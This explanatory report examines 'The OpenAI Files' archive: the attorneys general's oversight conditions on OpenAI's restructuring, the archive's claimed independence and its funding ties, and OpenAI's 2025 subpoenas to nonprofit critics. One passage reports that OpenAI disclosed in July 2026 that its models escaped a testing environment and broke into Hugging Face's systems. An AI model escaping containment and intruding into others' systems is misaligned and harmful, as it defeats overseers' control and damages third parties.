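The attorneys general obtained the most on oversight. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

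Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, said he was "thrilled" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company.

There is now a little evidence from the Musk trial, where Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Still, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to give the nonprofit a second director who served only on its board. By September it had not done so, nor had it published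 its first annual report.

The committee faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain the models. It also found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. These are reasons to doubt that the committee can use its powers well, though much relevant information is still private.

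The archive's complaint about how OpenAI defines an independent director also remains relevant. Under the new conditions, a majority of the company's directors must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. This is a better test, but the company's board decides who passes it. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

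### Did the archive affect the outcome?

Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum mentions the archive. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, eight months before the launch, and Bonta said in October 2025 that his had lasted a year and a half. The archive's three main demands were also in Not For Private Gain's letter of April 2025, which the Tech Oversight Project had signed. Where the conditions match those demands, the officials could have taken the idea from the letter or from their own advisers, so the match is not evidence that they read the archive, though they may have.

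The archive did have at least one identifiable use. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain cited the page on board conflicts in a footnote, to support its concern that some supposedly independent directors had ties that might bias them. Its lead authors had organised the August letter with The Midas Project, so the citation came from an ally, but it suggests that the archive was useful for reference.

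### An archive left as it was

The makers do not seem to have kept the archive up to date. A copy of the front page saved on 22 March 2026 gives the date of the last update as 18 June 2025, although they could have changed the inner pages without changing that date. The front page still describes the restructuring as a plan, five months after OpenAI completed it. The Midas Project's home page, also saved in March 2026, refers to an "upcoming restructuring".

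The makers present the archive as the most comprehensive collection to date. But a reader who found it in 2026 would not learn from the front page that the profit caps were gone, that the attorneys general had imposed conditions, or that Sutskever had since testified under oath about the memo behind Altman's firing. The unchanged page still has some value for historians as a record of what the critics believed in June 2025.

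## How independent was the archive of OpenAI's rivals?

*The OpenAI Files* claims "complete editorial independence" at the foot of its front page. It also denies receiving money, editorial direction, "assistance, or support of any kind" from Elon Musk, his company xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or "any other OpenAI competitor". The Verge reported the claim on launch day. Two months later, OpenAI's lawyers demanded a great many documents, including some that would have tested the claim.

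### What the statement covers

The makers' denial is quite broad. It covers help as well as money, and it isn't limited to money for the archive, so a general grant from Google to either group would make it false. The companies it names include Microsoft, which was a major investor in OpenAI as well as a competitor.

But the makers don't name their funders on the front page, and Tech Oversight Project didn't name them in the launch press release. The denial also doesn't cover people who own part of a competitor. An early investor in Anthropic could have paid for the whole archive without making the denial false, although most readers would want to know.

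Whether rivals gave "assistance" is harder to judge. The makers quote Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic by then, but quoting a public post is not help from Anthropic. The confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees are less clear, because people who leave OpenAI often go to work for its rivals. Readers can't know whether any of Johnston's sources had done so, but if one had, he could fairly say that the help came from a person rather than a company.

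### The Midas Project's money

In its late-2024 fundraising appeal, The Midas Project said its money had come mainly from individual donors. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The San Francisco Foundation, a critic of OpenAI, has the same initials but is a separate organisation. The Midas Project had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year.

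Johnston later said that The Midas Project brought in less than $75,000 in 2024, and that OpenAI could have looked this up in the group's tax return. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

The small budget is a good argument against a lavish secret backer, but it doesn't show who the backers were. An American charity's public tax return gives its total income but usually not its donors' names. A single modest gift can also make up much of a budget this small. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid its grant in 2024, that grant was more than two-fifths of the year's income.

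The figure is also for the wrong year, since Johnston wrote the report in 2025, when The Midas Project may have had more money. The Midas Project says on its home page that it relies on donations from the public, but it doesn't name any donors there. Some of these donations are small. In *Make Sure AI Benefits Everyone*, a supporter named Caleb had raised $490 from five people for The Midas Project and another nonprofit together.

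The Midas Project also has a policy of refusing money from the companies it monitors and their leaders. That would rule out a gift from Musk or Anthropic's founders, but not one from an outside investor in Anthropic. The policy would be stronger evidence of the archive's independence if the group adopted it before the archive came out in June 2025. The group's home page doesn't mention the policy or give a date for it.

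### A funder with a stake in Anthropic

The $31,000 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and invested again in the next round. So the largest institutional grant that The Midas Project had disclosed came from an investor in one of the competitors on the makers' list. He probably still owned part of Anthropic in 2024, because shares in a private company are hard to sell, but his investments don't show how much.

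The grant does not contradict the independence statement, since Tallinn is not Anthropic. But it means that a funder of one of the makers could gain financially if OpenAI did badly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, wanted to know whether the backers of the company's critics "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". Tallinn very likely did, and OpenAI could have worked that out from public information without a subpoena.

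The grant is weak evidence that a rival steered the archive, though, because the way the fund chose its grants makes a covert plan against OpenAI hard to believe. Twelve advisers, called recommenders, estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software turned their estimates into recommended sums. But Tallinn decided how much to defer to each adviser and could adjust the results at the end, so he kept the final say.

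The main panel of six recommended The Midas Project's entire grant. Two smaller panels recommended nothing, and a calculation that averaged all the advisers' views also came to zero. The group had asked for about $150,000 and got about a fifth of it. Recommendations across the round totaled about $19 million, and The Midas Project's share was less than 0.2%. The money was for general support, and Johnston did not start writing the report until the following spring.

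(The fund's table also shows $10,000 beside the grant, and a footnote could lead a reader to think this was extra. It was almost certainly an advance on the $31,000. The amounts shown this way add up to about $4.8 million, which matches the total that the fund had paid out early.)

Tallinn's money also went to other participants in the dispute. The same round included recommendations of $50,000 for Encode and $278,000 for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, both of which OpenAI later subpoenaed. Another $520,000 was for the Tarbell Fellowship, which supports early-career journalists. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes Tarbell's arrangements with Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge. OpenAI had complained about an October 2025 NBC article, probably the one about its subpoenas. People familiar with the arrangements told Semafor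 that the fellows answered to the newsrooms' editors, not to Tarbell.

Zvi, the blogger who attacked the restructuring, was also an adviser in the 2024 grant round, though on one of the smaller panels that recommended nothing for The Midas Project. These ties don't make any claim in the archive false, but several of the nonprofits, bloggers and press outlets that might be counted as separate voices against OpenAI have ties to the same donor. The makers could have disclosed the grant and Tallinn's investment in a sentence, which would have made their statement of independence more convincing.

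### Tech Oversight's backers

The Tech Oversight Project's known funders are Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies. Neither competes with OpenAI. Tech Oversight has also partnered with DuckDuckGo, which runs a private search engine, and Proton, which offers encrypted email.

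These companies are mainly rivals of Google, which fits Tech Oversight's original interest in competition law. Because ChatGPT can also search the web, DuckDuckGo could count as a competitor on a broad reading of "any other OpenAI competitor", but it would be a stretch to call it a rival in the sense the makers meant. There is no sign that DuckDuckGo or Proton had anything to do with the archive. It is unclear whether Tech Oversight spent any of its funders' money on the archive, or how the two groups divided the costs.

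### Independent but not neutral

Both makers run campaigns and had strong views about OpenAI, but a group can have such views and still be financially independent of OpenAI's competitors. In 2024 Johnston sat on PauseAI's board. That is a good reason to check whether he selected evidence fairly, but it gives little reason to suspect him of working for Anthropic or xAI, since a pause in AI development would stop them too.

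The makers also campaign against other technology companies, including Google, Meta and Cognition, so they are unlikely to be fronts for a rival. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston has said Musk runs xAI so badly that OpenAI looks "saintly in comparison".

The archive covers only OpenAI, so readers can't use it to judge whether Anthropic or xAI has kept its promises any better. A customer or an employee choosing between the companies could easily end up thinking worse of OpenAI alone. OpenAI's competitors could therefore benefit from the archive even if they had no part in it.

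### The subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, fifteen days after the open letter that The Midas Project had helped organise, Johnston's roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. The man worked for Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston was in California and eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one addressed to him and one to The Midas Project.

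A subpoena of this kind is a court-backed demand for documents. In American civil cases, a party's lawyers can usually send one to someone outside the case without asking a judge first, and the recipient can object. OpenAI sent these as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit over its move away from being a nonprofit. By the time of the trial, Musk wanted as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman and the reversal of the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

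OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask some questions. It had filed its own claims accusing Musk of harassing the company, and secret payments from him to its critics would have been relevant to those claims. Zvi reports in *OpenAI #15* that Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator who had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups, accepted this. But Page thought the requests had to be narrow and have some factual basis, and he found that they met neither condition.

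Some of OpenAI's requests asked specifically about links to Musk or Meta. Others asked The Midas Project to identify all its funders, with the date and amount of each contribution, and to hand over all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it. OpenAI also wanted documents about potential investments in the company. Since the archive is about OpenAI's governance, these requests would have covered nearly everything Johnston had gathered for it. He said that in practice OpenAI was asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring.

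At least seven nonprofits disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. The Tech Oversight Project, which published the archive with The Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 2025. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to find out who paid for the archive, it would have made sense to ask both groups. The Midas Project's role in the August letter may have mattered more. In its subpoena to Encode, which had also helped organise the letter, OpenAI asked about any involvement by Musk in it.

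### Kwon's explanation and Johnston's reply

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X in October. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with one another. When people objected that the requests were too broad, he replied that lawyers normally start with broad language and then negotiate what the other side will produce.

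Johnston answered that The Midas Project was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. It therefore began around March 2024, and Musk had first sued OpenAI at the end of February, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. His suspicion of that timing was much less justified. The group's first target was Cognition, which would have been a strange priority for an organisation that Musk had set up to attack OpenAI.

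Kwon's best argument for subpoenaing Encode was that it had filed a brief in Musk's case as an outside party, arguing that stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. That argument did not apply to The Midas Project, which had filed nothing in the case. Like Musk, it had criticised the restructuring plan, but so had dozens of Californian charities.

OpenAI seems to have had little other evidence. It suspected that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, another of the groups, was connected to Musk partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners were an elderly couple who had given the company the street's former name.

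Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI whether Musk funded him if it had asked. His answer would have been "man I wish", as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reported. That probably would not have satisfied the company, because the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk and still got a subpoena.

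Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's conduct was. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might suit a fight between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered similar cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company doing this, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought "scorched earth" was far too strong a description. Lee also suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired very aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Zvi found this hard to reconcile with Kwon's posts. Kwon could have said that OpenAI's lawyers had gone too far, but instead called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step".

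Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said he was possibly risking his whole career by posting it.

### How the demand ended

In August, the judge said the court was reconsidering its earlier decision to let OpenAI look into Musk's attempts to acquire the company, after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that by 29 August a magistrate judge had blocked, for the time being, further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any role Meta had played in it. The ruling weakened OpenAI's case for asking nonprofits about the offer, but it did not decide whether The Midas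 Project had to name its donors.

Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to hand over everything. In October Field reported that Johnston had avoided doing so "for now". By then Kwon had written of the subpoena to Encode that "discovery is now closed, and that's that", while complaining that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. The subpoenas to Johnston were part of the same case, so OpenAI probably let them lapse too, but neither side seems to have announced a formal end to them.

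No evidence that Musk funded The Midas Project appears to have become public, either then or after the trial in spring 2026. This supports the makers' independence statement, but less strongly than if OpenAI had seen the full donor list and found nothing. Johnston had good reasons to withhold the list, but without it the statement still depends mostly on the makers' word. The group's small income and OpenAI's failure to produce any evidence against the statement also support it.

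### What the subpoenas cost

The documents OpenAI wanted included records of Johnston's confidential conversations and private information about people who had signed the open letter. Handing them over would have revealed to OpenAI which of its former staff had talked. Johnston's sources seem to have avoided exposure, but anyone considering speaking to him later would have reason to worry about a future subpoena.

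He also tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited concern about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The others may have had different reasons, since a tiny nonprofit that publicly accuses large companies of misconduct is risky to insure anyway. Johnston thought that making a group uninsurable was "another way of constraining speech", whether or not OpenAI had intended it.

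The subpoenas may also have made it harder for The Midas Project to widen its funding. Johnston wrote in his 2024 appeal that some institutions found the group hard to support because its adversarial work carried legal and reputational risks. If such funders stay away, the group will depend more on individual donors, whose names the public usually cannot check.
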